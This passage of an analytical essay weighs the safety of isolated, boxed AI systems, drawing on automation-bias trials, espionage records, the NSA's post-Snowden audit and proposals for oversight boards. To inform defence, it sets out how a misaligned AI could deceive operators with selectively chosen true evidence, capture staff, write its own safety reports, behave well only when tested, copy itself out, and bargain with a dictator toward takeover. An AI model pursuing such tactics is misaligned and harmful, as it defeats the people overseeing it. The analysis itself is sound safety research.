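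A randomised trial gives firmer evidence of cause and effect. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 physicians, recruited in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of AI training that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases and were free to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. That group's diagnostic scores were 14 percentage points lower than the other group's after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points.

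Like the physicians in this trial, operators in a secure facility would receive training and use the system by choice. The trial differs in how often the advice was wrong. Anyone who learns the outcomes will soon notice that a system is wrong half the time, but these physicians did not learn them.

Even when people see the outcomes, they may not learn from them. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, had 223 physicians treat 60 fictitious patients each. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as hardly sensitive, and the physicians saw immediately whether each patient recovered. The labels were meaningless. In the second of two experiments the drug was also useless, since 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness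 at 68 out of 100 for the first group and 47 for the second, when the correct rating was 0.

The task was artificial, and unlike operators of an isolated system, the physicians had no hint that the labels might be wrong. But they received 60 clear results within one session, while an operator who passes on strategic advice may wait years for a single ambiguous result.

The study closest to Rushing's argument began by giving the AI a good record. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the AI was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced ones, the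 figures were 80% and 20%. Every group saw the ten correct ratings first, so the study cannot show how much that record contributed. The gap also overstates the harm from wrong ratings, since correct ratings presumably raised the higher figure.

Experts appear much more resistant in other studies. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%). *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists adopted a wrong AI answer to their detriment in only 0.2% of observations.

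Much of the difference arises because both pathology figures are shares of all assessments, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anybody. By that measure, the physicians in Chanda's study gave up a correct answer for wrong advice in 17 of 736 decisions, or 2.3%. As a share of the 48 decisions where this could have happened, the figure is 35%. The lower figure is useful to a hospital because it reflects how often the AI makes mistakes. But a misaligned system could choose when to be wrong, so the owners of an isolated system need to know how often people resist wrong advice.

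Experience seems to help people resist wrong advice from an AI. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a 2026 study of nearly 800 people who judged skin conditions with an AI that explained its reasoning. Wrong advice with a fluent explanation lowered laypeople's accuracy by about 21%, but primary care physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did. Physicians also deferred more if they saw the AI's answer before forming their own. A facility could require operators to write down their own view before seeing the AI's, although the physicians in Chanda's study did that and some still gave up correct answers.

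Rewarding people for being right may not protect them from a faulty AI's errors. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles in which the intuitive answer is often wrong, with an AI available to help. When the AI was faulty, it lowered accuracy whether or not participants had incentives to do well. The participants were members of the public with little at stake, so the result applies less directly to operators than the medical studies do.

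### Handing over judgement in ordinary use

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined how people use an AI in ordinary life, rather than in experiments that deliberately show them wrong answers. The study, led by researchers at Anthropic, used AI classifiers to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, the company's assistant, from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, or in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions.

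Severe cases of each appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. The most common, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076%. The researchers found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and that a user had taken an action at odds with their own values in 0.018%. They think both figures are probably underestimates because people don't always come back to say what they did. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1% of those about software.

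Operators would mostly discuss technical and official matters, so the low figure for software is mildly reassuring. But the study covered single conversations, so it could not track how one person's reliance grows over a year. Users who treated the AI as an authority were also more likely to show signs of having acted on a distortion. That attitude was rare among consumers but might be more common in a facility whose owners built the system because it knows more than its operators.

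The AI usually agreed with distorted beliefs the user already held and seldom invented them itself. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged as moderate or severe. A facility that judged its system by its operators' satisfaction might therefore end up favouring a version that confirmed their opinions.

### Two operators brief a minister

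An invented example shows how a misleading recommendation could reach a minister even though everyone does their job. A government wants to protect its electricity grid from cyberattack and has three research plans. Plan A would strengthen existing equipment, plan B would develop new control software, and plan C would study how to run the grid by hand in an emergency. An isolated system reads 400 secret reports on past incidents and recommends plan B. If the minister agrees, the system will write much of the new software, which will run outside the facility. Two operators, an engineer and a policy analyst, will brief the minister.

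Suppose plan B would have helped in only 100 of the 400 incidents. The system's report describes 12 incidents, all from those 100, and every statement in it is true.

The engineer looks up the 12 incidents and finds that the report describes each one accurately. She also repeats the simulation of plan B on a computer that the system has never touched, and gets the same result. But she has not checked how the system chose the 12. If she drew 12 incidents at random from the 400, plan B would have helped in about three of them on average, and the chance that it would have helped in all 12 is less than one in ten million. Checking a random sample would expose the problem in a day or two, but she would need a reason to distrust the report, and every citation in it has just proved correct.

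The analyst can check that the costs add up and that his two-page brief matches the report. He relies on the engineer for the technical case, and she has told him that the citations are sound. The minister can question both of them and ask for the case against plan B. If the analyst and engineer have the system write that case, it can choose the evidence there too. The minister then has a detailed report and the agreement of two trusted people, and may count these as three sources even though all three depend on the system's selection of evidence.

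In an open ministry, the recommendation would also reach grid companies, university engineers, budget officials and supporters of plan A. Some of them would have their own records of incidents, and plan A's supporters would have a motive to look for what the report left out. In a strict compartment, none of them would see it. If each independent reader had a 20% chance of noticing the skewed selection, the chance that somebody noticed would be 89% with ten readers and 36% with two. If the analyst simply followed the engineer, they would count as one reader, and the chance would be 20%.

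These percentages are invented too, and the medical studies did not test secrecy, so the claim that compartments weaken checking is an inference from who is allowed to read what. Compartments could also improve checking if the few people inside had more time and better access to the original files than outside critics would. That seems unlikely with only two operators to check all of the system's work.

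### Which outputs people can check

None of this would matter much if people could test every output on its merits. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* proposes a way to do this for a system that only answers questions. Operators would ask only questions that people could answer themselves, given enough time. They would then pick perhaps a thousand of the system's answers at random and check them thoroughly. Because they would pick after the system had answered, it could not give correct answers only where it would be checked.

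If operators checked a random sample of 1,000 answers and found them all correct, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the system's answers were wrong. That would be excellent evidence against frequent deception, but weak evidence against a rare, well-chosen lie. If the system answered 100,000 questions and lied about one, the sample would have a 1% chance of including that lie. Operators could instead check every very important answer, but nobody can check many of those in time.

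| Output | How people can check it without the system | What the check can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof of a theorem | Run a proof checker | Whether it is the right theorem |
| Measured result, such as the strength of an alloy | Repeat the measurement with their own instruments | Properties that nobody measured |
| Computer program | Test it and read the code | Behaviour that appears only in untested conditions |
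| Summary of files | Compare it with a random sample of the originals | A single crucial omission |
| Forecast | Wait for the outcome | Whether one success or failure was luck |
| Strategy | Check its facts and costs | How the alternatives would have turned out |
| Assessment of the system's own safety | Run tests that the system did not design | Different behaviour outside the tests |

The outputs near the top of the table are fairly easy to verify, so a facility's owners could release them without relying much on anyone's trust in the system. Programs and summaries are in between, because checking them takes more work and is less conclusive. The last three are the hardest to verify, and ministers are especially likely to want them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder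 to corroborate. If operators behave the same way, they will rely on the system most for the outputs that are hardest to check.

Operators may also trust a system too much on hard questions because it has done well on easy ones. They might score hundreds of its one-month forecasts, find them accurate, and then accept a 20-year forecast on which a national strategy depends. The short forecasts are evidence of ability, but they are much weaker evidence that the system is honest about the long one, because a misaligned system would have good reason to answer truthfully whenever people would soon learn the truth.

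Comparing several AI systems, as the multi-box proposal would, can help with some of these checks. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of a similar comparison with 72 physicians, who could consult ChatGPT on six cases. The researchers had again put errors into three of its recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average of three unrelated AI models' assessments. These physicians' diagnostic scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the others', though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

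In that trial, the researchers planted errors only in ChatGPT's answers, so the other models did not share them. Several isolated systems, however, might share a flaw. They would also be of little use in the grid example if they saw only the 12 incidents in the report, because they would need all 400 to notice that the selection was skewed.

Safety assessments are a special case because they can determine how much freedom the system gets. Suppose the rules let operators connect it to another network after a year without warning signs, and the system compiles the yearly report from its own logs. The operators would then be following the rules while relying on the system's own account, and each clean report would increase their trust. The owners can require evidence from tests that the system did not design, run or summarise. Even then, an unsafe system may produce the same results as a safe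 one by behaving well when it expects a test.

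## What vetting and joint decisions can offset

The owners of an isolated facility can choose who works there and how many people must agree before anything leaves. Both precautions are easier with a small staff. The best reason to keep the list of operators short is that it allows the careful screening and training Babcock and colleagues had in mind.

### Why a short list is easier to vet

A small facility can also reject many suitable applicants and still fill its posts. Suppose 1,000 people apply for ten posts, and ten of the applicants would give way to the system. If managers hire at random, they have about a 10% chance of hiring at least one of those ten. If they first use a test that rejects nine of the ten but also wrongly rejects half of everybody else, one susceptible person remains among 496, and the chance of hiring that person falls to about 2%. An organisation filling 500 posts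 from the same applicants would have to hire everyone who passed, including the susceptible person.

This advantage depends on a test that picks out the right people. A rough test exists for some dangers. Babcock and colleagues warn that an employee might deliberately release a system for ideological reasons, that a laboratory with a working prototype is likely to attract spies, and that the stress of high stakes leads to mistakes. Background checks address the first two dangers and training may help with the third, but none of the three starts with the system itself.

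In an online debate about the AI-box games, one participant objected that no competent facility would let a lone gatekeeper release the AI. They argued that several people should be present and a good number of them should have to agree, because a group of mutually suspicious people is much harder to convince than one person. Another participant replied that extra gatekeepers could make things worse, because each is another target with their own weaknesses. If the best candidate already has the job, every addition lowers the average quality. Somebody who could resist the AI might also not resist a colleague it had already persuaded.

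The decline in quality as more operators are hired could raise the risk a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system has a 0.1% chance of capturing the best candidate, 0.2% for the second best, and so on up to 1% for the tenth. If any operator can release an output alone, the risk is 0.1% with only the best candidate and 5.4% with all ten. Ten operators as good as the best would bring the risk to only about 1%, so most of the increase comes from hiring weaker people.

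The reply therefore supports having few operators, as Babcock and colleagues do for a different reason, but it doesn't count against requiring agreement. Requiring both of the two best candidates to approve a release gives the system an extra obstacle and lowers the risk to one in 500,000, if the captures are independent. The two participants were partly discussing different questions, since one cared about how many people must agree and the other about how many people the system can reach. A short list of operators, several of whom must agree, would partly satisfy both.

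Another participant thought that none of this would matter against a superintelligence, which would find a group of people only slightly more complicated than one person. That may be right, and it is a good reason not to consult a superintelligence at all, but we can infer little from it about the less capable systems that would probably come first.

### How often cleared people turn

Governments have vetted people for decades, so records of espionage give some idea of how often vetted people betray their government's trust. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study published by the US Defense Department's personnel security research centre, covers 209 Americans who spied, tried to spy or committed related offences such as leaking secrets. At least 138 of them held a security clearance when they began.

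| Period in which the offence began | Offenders | Held a clearance at the start | Cleared offenders per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 51 | 1.5 |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 50 | 5.0 |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 37 | 1.4 |

Calculating a rate also requires the number of clearance holders. If we assume for illustration that it averaged three million after 1990, then each year about one holder in 2.1 million began an offence that later came to light. The rate would be one in 1.4 million with two million holders, and one in 3.5 million with five million. At one in 2.1 million, the chance that a staff of ten would include such an offender over ten years is about one in 21,000.

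That is far too low to use for an isolated facility, partly because the study counts only people who were found out. Martin and Mercer (2025) warn in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* that organisations tend to mistake a lack of evidence of insiders for evidence that there are none. The most recent group is also likely to grow as more cases surface. Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Velazquez in 1983. She later worked as a lawyer for several US government agencies, and her case became public only in 2013. If investigators caught only one offender in 100, the chance for ten operators over ten years would be about one in 210.

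The yearly number also changes with circumstances. It more than tripled in the 1980s, when many young servicemen tried to sell secrets, often without success. A facility that opened during a war or a political crisis could not assume that the rate from quieter years would hold.

A bigger problem is that most cleared people have probably never had to refuse a recruiter. Of the offenders who began after 1990, 60% volunteered, about a quarter were recruited by foreign intelligence services, and the rest were recruited by family or friends. An isolated system, by contrast, is in contact with every operator every working day.

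A more relevant figure would be how often attempts to recruit cleared people succeed. If foreign services recruited the same share of the 37 cleared offenders, they recruited about nine in 26 years, or one every three years. The number of people they approached is not public. If they approached 300 cleared people a year, about one approach in 900 produced an offender who was later found out. If they approached only 30 a year, about one in 90 did. A system that tried once to recruit each of ten operators would have a 1.1% chance of winning over at least one of them at the lower success rate and an 11% chance at the higher one. The low rate of espionage is therefore compatible with quite different levels of resistance to a determined recruiter.

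### Insiders whom vetting missed

Herbig's study includes several people who spied for decades. Walter Kendall Myers began spying for Cuba with his wife in 1978, and a Cuban intelligence officer directed him to look for a job in the Washington area with access to secrets. He became a State Department analyst in 1985, with a Secret clearance and later a Top Secret one. He memorised some of what he read, which a search at the door could not detect. The FBI arrested the couple in 2009, about two years after he retired.

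Myers was already an agent when he received his clearances, but according to Martin and Mercer, most known insiders turn after they join. Herbig's figures on age fit this, as half of the offenders since 1990 were at least 40 when they began. A background investigation before hiring would have found nothing in somebody who turned 15 years later, so vetting has to continue for as long as a person has access.

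Offenders also tend to be caught late. Three-quarters of those since 1990 passed on information before anyone stopped them. An intelligence agency still gains a great deal by catching a spy after several years, because it can prevent further losses. The owners of an isolated system might gain much less from catching an operator late, because the system may need the operator's help only once.

Restricting who knows what doesn't solve this problem either. During the Second World War, General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project, tried to limit workers' knowledge to what their jobs required. Even so, two physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, separately gave the Soviet Union important information about the bomb. The project couldn't exclude everyone who understood the weapon, because it needed such people to design it. The limits presumably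 reduced the number of other workers who could have done the same damage. An isolated facility can likewise keep most people away from its AI system's output, but it has to admit the few who can use that output.

Fuchs, Hall and the Myerses knew whom they were helping. Operators who unknowingly pass on a misleading report would not appear in Herbig's figures, because they would have committed no crime.

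### The NSA's attempt to rely on fewer people

The National Security Agency has publicly tried to make itself safer by trusting fewer people. Between August 2012 and May 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents from its systems. He had worked as a system administrator, a job that involves keeping an organisation's computers running and therefore often comes with unusually wide access.

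In August 2013 the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, said that the agency was cutting its system administrators by about 90%. It had about 1,000 of them, according to HITB's *NSA to cut system administrators by 90 percent to limit data access*. Silicon UK's *NSA To Lay Off 90 Percent Of Its System Administrators* reports that the agency had planned to automate much of this work even before the leak and was now speeding up. The Washington Times (2013) reported that the cuts would come over the following years, as the agency moved to a cloud system in which machines transferred and stored the data.

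The security expert Bruce Schneier doubted that anyone could automate 90% of an administrator's job or that doing so would improve security. In *NSA Increasing Security by Firing 90% of Its Sysadmins* (2013), he argued that computer systems need trusted people to run them. He argued that an agency with as much computing power as the NSA would need thousands of administrators, and that some of them would become whistleblowers.

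The Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) examined seven of the 40 security measures that the NSA had introduced after the leak. One was to reduce the number of privileged users, people with more access than ordinary work requires, including system administrators. The NSA told the Inspector General that it had completed this measure in July 2013.

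The Inspector General disagreed, finding that the agency had not known how many privileged users it had before it started and had since lost the spreadsheet listing them. The agency revoked some users' access and made them reapply, but it could not document how many people had privileged access before or after. Once a new enrolment process began, the number of privileged users rose steadily.

The agency also tried to reduce the number of people allowed to move data on removable media, such as portable drives. These people resemble the operator who carries a file out of an air-gapped facility. Again, the agency did not know how many it had, because its list had become corrupted in the months before the leak. In early 2014 it made everybody reapply, compared the number of requests with its own unsupported estimate of the earlier total, and called the difference a reduction. The number of people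 allowed to move data this way then rose over the next 12 months.

The published audit redacts the actual counts and includes people who aren't system administrators, so it doesn't show how close Alexander came to his 90%. The agency defended its record as "a good news story" and said it had made extensive progress in a short time while doing its job. It also pointed out that nobody can eliminate insider risk entirely. The auditors accepted this last point but concluded that the agency's measures had not fully met their purpose.

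This is only one agency, and it was far larger than the facility imagined here and had to keep thousands of connected systems running. A new facility could start with ten operators and never hire more. But the audit gives reason to doubt that managers would know how many people could open a channel. The earlier arithmetic took this number, N, as given. An agency whose business is secrecy could not say what its own N was, and when it tried to lower N, the demands of daily work raised it again.

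Alexander's plan also replaced people with software. If managers of an AI facility replaced some administrators by letting the isolated system maintain its own computers, they would give it some of the access that isolation is supposed to deny. They could use simpler software instead, but somebody would have to maintain that too.

### What a clearance selects for

Before an organisation trusts a person, it may check their identity, criminal record, education and work history, according to Martin and Mercer. It may also look for large debts, psychological weaknesses, suspicious travel and links to hostile groups. Some employers add a psychological assessment, because narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism are associated with a slightly higher risk of harmful behaviour. Martin and Mercer say that there is limited evidence that much of personnel security works, and that practitioners still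 struggle to find reliable signs that somebody is about to turn against their organisation.

These checks address the reasons people have spied. Money was a motive for 28% of Herbig's offenders since 1990, down from more than 40% in each earlier period. Divided loyalties came next at 22%, followed by grievances and the wish to please somebody. A check on debts or foreign ties may catch some people with the first two motives. It would also protect an isolated facility against a foreign government that wanted to steal the system, and such theft may be a more familiar danger than the system itself.

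A misaligned system with no link to the outside would have trouble paying anyone, and it has no country for an operator to be loyal to. It may still find an operator with a grievance or strong convictions, so vetting still has some use. But the last section described experts who accepted wrong advice from an AI because it was usually right or seemed well supported. Bank statements and travel records don't show whether an applicant would make the same mistake.

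In the example of 1,000 applicants, a test unrelated to susceptibility to the system rejects susceptible and resistant people at the same rate, so the chance of hiring at least one susceptible person stays at about 10% however many applicants the managers turn away. Vetting may even make things slightly worse if it favours people who follow procedures without question, because a system that writes the test log can get its program released through such people.

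Managers could try to measure resistance directly by having applicants work with an AI that usually gives good advice, planting some errors, and seeing who finds them. This would probably be more informative than a debt check, but an applicant who finds all 40 planted errors may still miss up to 7% of similar ones, at 95% confidence. Applicants would also know they were being tested, and might check more carefully than they would during routine work two years later. A capable system might also make kinds of mistakes that nobody thought to plant.

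Training has a similar problem. To learn which training works, managers need to see trained people succeed and fail against a system as capable as the one they fear. They can practise with weaker systems, but they can't assume the lessons carry over to stronger ones. Babcock and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody had explored countermeasures to the arguments people had used to get out of the box in role-playing games.

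Changing the conditions operators work under may reduce the risk more than selecting them carefully. Babcock and colleagues suggest preventing a system from accumulating information about its researchers between runs, which would make it harder to get to know an operator over months. A more recent proposal would allow only dedicated staff to talk to a newly trained system, and would give them no control over the laboratory's other computers. A system that won over one of these staff would gain much less, however well or badly they had been vetted, but it could still mislead everyone who relied on that person's reports.

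### Two signatures and one source

A two-person rule prevents anyone from carrying out a sensitive action alone. It is most useful against a person who has turned, because the second person can refuse to help or report what they see. It also catches some honest mistakes. Requiring two operators instead of one sharply reduced the risk under the independence assumption used earlier, especially when staff were well vetted.

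Some two-person rules govern access, so that two people have to be present to open a server room or connect a cable. Others govern judgement, so that two people have to agree that a report is sound or a program is safe. For an access rule, it matters little whether both people consult the same AI. If policy forbids connecting the cable, the second person only has to notice that somebody is about to connect it.

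A rule restricting access to a room gives less protection if the equipment inside is open to anybody who gets in. The National Security Agency introduced an access rule for its data centres and machine rooms after 2013. The Inspector General visited four sites, saw unlocked server racks and other unsecured equipment at three of them, and found that the agency had no guidance on managing the keys.

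A judgement rule has a weakness that better locks can't fix. Suppose each of two reviewers has a probability m of missing a dangerous output, and the correlation between their mistakes is ρ. A correlation of 0 means that one reviewer's mistake tells you nothing about the other's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always make the same mistakes. The chance that both miss the danger is

m² + ρ·m·(1 − m)

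The table compares a pair of reviewers who each miss 35% of dangerous outputs with a pair who each miss 1%. The 35% figure is the share of correct answers that physicians in the dermatology study abandoned when the AI was wrong.

| Correlation between their mistakes | Both miss, if each misses 35% | Both miss, if each misses 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 15% | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 0.51% |
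| 1 | 35% | 1% |

Correlated mistakes reduce the benefit of a second reviewer most for the better pair. If that pair's mistakes are unrelated, the second reviewer reduces the risk 100-fold, but a correlation of only 0.1 cuts this to about ninefold. Careful vetting and training may lower each reviewer's error rate, m, but the benefit of the second reviewer then depends almost entirely on the correlation, ρ.

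Two operators who read the same system's summary, like the engineer and the analyst in the grid example, are likely to have a high ρ. They may also have similar training and have passed the same vetting, which could lead them to miss the same problems. Choosing a second reviewer from a different profession might help a little, but having that reviewer work from the original files would help more.

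The second reviewer may also follow the first. Some people in the debate about gatekeepers worried that a system could win over one person and then use that person to influence others. Espionage cases offer some support for this worry. Marta Velazquez befriended Ana Montes when both were graduate students and recruited her for Cuban intelligence. Montes spied for 17 years and became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top official on Cuba. Family or friends brought in about 40% of the recruited espionage offenders since 1990.

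The risk of one in 500,000 for the two best candidates is based on the assumption that neither can influence the other. If a candidate captured by the system instead had a one in ten chance of winning over the other, the risk would be about one in 3,300, or 150 times as high. That is still only a tenth of the 0.3% risk if either could act alone, so requiring both to agree is worthwhile even if they are friends.

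Independent review is hardest to arrange in the facilities that most want to stay small. A second reviewer who goes back to 400 secret reports needs days instead of minutes, the expertise to understand them, and permission to see them. If only two people have that permission and both use the system every day, anyone who could give the second signature already depends on the system. The facility can vet and add a third person who stays away from the system, or it can accept that two signatures give little more protection than one.

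## From one operator to control of a state

An isolated system that captures an operator still controls nothing outside the facility. For this to lead to takeover, the operator must first change what leaves the building, by passing on something misleading, holding back a warning or opening a connection. Someone with authority must then act on it. Finally, the effect must last after it is discovered, because a government that finds out can usually reverse its decision, dismiss the operator and switch off the machine.

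Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of these steps has a 30% chance of happening once the earlier ones have. A capture then leads to takeover 2.7% of the time. If the captured operator is also the person with authority, only the last step remains and the figure rises to 30%, about 11 times as high.

### A technician, an analyst and a head of government

A technician who maintains the machine may be able to connect it to a network. The system could then reach the outside without help from anyone in authority. But colleagues can find a cable and unplug it, so much depends on how quickly the system can be copied out. If its files take up one terabyte, copying them takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second and about nine days at ten megabits per second. A facility with slow links and daily inspections would therefore have a good chance of stopping a full copy. A small program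 written by the system could get out much sooner, though it would presumably be less capable than the system.

An analyst who briefs leaders can give an isolated system influence without connecting it to a network. The analyst in the grid example passed on a misleading recommendation in good faith, and because the mistake looked like ordinary policy advice, it may take years to discover. But the minister has to accept the recommendation, and a later minister can drop it. A captured analyst is most dangerous when a single decision gives the system something it will keep after the analyst leaves, such as software of its own design running the electricity grid.

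When a head of government consults the system directly, nobody else selects the output or compares it with other advice first. If the system captures that person, it has captured the one who would normally order a shutdown. Hastings-Woodhouse would let the president halt a training run immediately, but she points out that an air-gapped data centre can't have a remote switch, so the order has to go through a designated person inside. Either of them could fail to stop the system, which is a good reason to let other staff start a pause as well.

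Even a head of government needs other people to obey orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Some needed only a few battalions, because the plotters kept the rest of the army from intervening. So a small group can sometimes take a state, but it has always needed soldiers, and the report notes that even coup attempts are rare in mature democracies. An elected leader who follows an AI's advice also has to deal with ministers, courts and the next election, any of which may end the AI's influence.

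### What an AI could offer a dictator

A dictator faces fewer of these obstacles. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that in a strict hierarchy an AI needs to influence only the leaders, because they can direct everybody else. The paper suggests that a rogue AI might persuade a dictator to further its goals by offering technological or political advantages.

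They add that an AI with internet access could also acquire money or material for blackmail. Isolation prevents that, but it doesn't prevent the AI from offering technological and political advantages, because a government would build such a system to provide them. A dictator who has already received a better missile design knows the system is valuable, and he may give it more access simply because he wants more designs.

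He also has good reasons to refuse. A system that can make him stronger could do the same for a rival, and he can take the missile design without removing the air gap. Bengio and colleagues expect a bargain between people and a self-preserving AI to last only until the AI can win without it. A dictator who understood this would never give the system anything in return that made it harder to switch off. Bengio and colleagues also note that an AI that tries to persuade somebody risks revealing part of its plan. But the system could earn his trust first and then favour one of two options he was already considering, and he might never notice that there was a bargain.

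Bengio and colleagues cite an earlier argument that autocracies are more likely to make such mistakes because they lack checks and balances. This is plausible, since subordinates who spot an error may be afraid to mention it, but it is an argument about institutions and has not been measured. The AI would also have to turn the dictator's obedience into lasting power. Until robots can replace human workers, an AI depends on people for electricity and hardware, and the dictator's successor may shut it down. The most dangerous concessions are therefore those that would outlast the dictator, such as copies of the system elsewhere or control over weapons and factories.

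### A few dozen people judging the system

In the secret project that the AI Futures Project predicts, a few dozen people check the system and a similarly small group makes the decisions. It estimates that companies already wait three to nine months to announce a new capability, and it expects their leaders to extend this delay because they fear public alarm, faster competition and being shut down. If AI does most of the research, fewer people also need to know about the project.

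Its argument for why the White House would be involved is that a president who first hears about the project from a whistleblower might close it, while one who already shares the secret and believes that it protects the country from China is more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor. Somebody could then discover that the system is misleading its operators and tell the president without changing anything.

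AI Futures Project compares the AI project's decisions with one in the wartime atomic bomb programme, when some physicists worried that the first test would ignite the atmosphere. After calculation and debate, they concluded that the test was safe. The AI project would face equally serious questions but have much less basis for calculation, because no established theory predicts which goals a system will acquire in training. Its staff might, for example, be able to retrain the system so that people could monitor its reasoning. Retraining would take time and money and make the system less capable, and it might not work. Leaders who had already approved the existing methods would have a motive to decide that it was unnecessary.

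The physicists were a small, secretive group and they were right, so people can judge correctly in secret. The case against secrecy rests on a forecast of how people will act given their incentives, and the events of 2026 fit that forecast only partly. OpenAI disclosed its agents' unauthorised activity, but the government's supervision of unreleased models is largely secret. AI Futures Project says it is not confident in its argument and is even less confident in any particular policy.

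It used to oppose openness because it expected publicity to make rivals race harder. It now expects them to race about as hard as they can anyway, and to learn the main facts by spying. The atomic bomb programme stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. If an AI project went the same way, secrecy would keep out the people who could correct its mistakes but do much less to keep out its rivals.

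### One project or several

Centralisation means a single project trains all of the most advanced AI systems in a country or alliance. Such a project need not be isolated or secret, though governments might well want it to be both. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) describes two main benefits. A single project leaves fewer security systems that could fail and has more money to spend on each. It also removes the pressure to race against other Western projects.

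The second benefit could matter a lot for isolation. Babcock and colleagues doubted that competing developers would accept burdensome containment. A project could more easily accept an air gap, slow reviews and long pauses if it had no domestic rivals that might release a product in the meantime.

In their essay, Davidson and Hadshar doubt that either benefit is as large as it looks. Regulation could also reduce racing between companies, and companies sometimes compete to look safer. China might respond to a single American project by speeding up and trying harder to steal its work. A single project would not necessarily be small, either. In their example, three companies with 100 employees each become a national project with 1,000, which gives a spy more people to approach.

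Their best guess is that centralisation would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate so much power in one organisation. They call this very uncertain and list several ways it could be wrong. For example, their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, below 10%, could be too low. Many others put it higher, and someone who thinks misalignment is much more likely might reasonably accept more concentration of power to reduce that risk.

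Readers who replied to the essay objected that each project is another chance to build a misaligned system. The arithmetic resembles the earlier calculation for operators. If each project independently has a 5% chance of building one, there is a 23% chance that at least one of five projects does. One of the authors replied that each project is also another chance to get alignment right, and that a single success could help everybody. If each project independently has a 40% chance of success, there is a 92% chance that at least one of five succeeds.

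Both calculations are correct. The critic and the author disagree about whether one misaligned system can do more harm than an aligned one can prevent. The critic thought it could, because destroying things is easier than protecting them. The author thought that for the next few years one responsible project would do more good than one bad project would do harm, but that this could easily reverse once AI became superhuman and could design world-ending weapons. Takeover is mostly a worry about superhuman systems, so the author's concession gives the critic's argument more weight here than it has for today's models.

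Another critic argued that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them. Suppose a thief has a 50% chance of stealing the model from one central project. With three projects and only a 33% chance at each, the thief would have a 70% chance of stealing at least one model. A stolen copy could run on a connected machine, which would undo much of the benefit of isolating the original. The reply was that the important thing is for every project to be secure enough, and that the US government could probably protect two to five projects to a high standard.

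A third reply was that a central project would be slower, which would be good. One author found this reasonable but preferred careful, targeted safety work to bureaucratic delay. Later in the exchange, after becoming more worried about racing, the author wrote that two projects were probably better than one, but also better than six. So the remaining disagreement is partly over a difference of a few projects, and Davidson and Hadshar think the number matters less than how well each is run.

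### A board and a dissent channel

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a centralised US project safer, but takes no position on whether the United States should centralise. The technical experts on her proposed board would be civilians. At set points, such as before training, internal use and each new permission, the technical staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe. The project could go ahead only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

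She contrasts this with the atomic bomb programme, where four physicists advised the committee on nuclear policy but were not full members, and nobody had to follow their advice. One of her models is the US board that oversees safety at nuclear weapons facilities. It has up to five members, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

A board like this makes it harder for a captured operator to give the system more power, but only if the board forms its view independently of the system. Hastings-Woodhouse would keep the person who carries out requests for an emergency pause from interacting with the model, in case it manipulated them. The same precaution would make sense for the board. She also suggests that the team estimating the project's risks could use the project's own models for forecasting, if the board approves. That would be a mistake with a system that might be misaligned,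 because the estimate would depend partly on the system whose risk it was meant to measure.

The proposal would give staff who disagree a dissent channel, a formal way to challenge a decision without going through their own managers. A representative could argue the case so that the employee stays anonymous, and the employee could appeal. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar process, in which three people, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, review the complaint. Such a process suits an agency with thousands of staff. In a facility with ten operators, the complaint itself may reveal who wrote it, because only two people might have seen the report it concerns.

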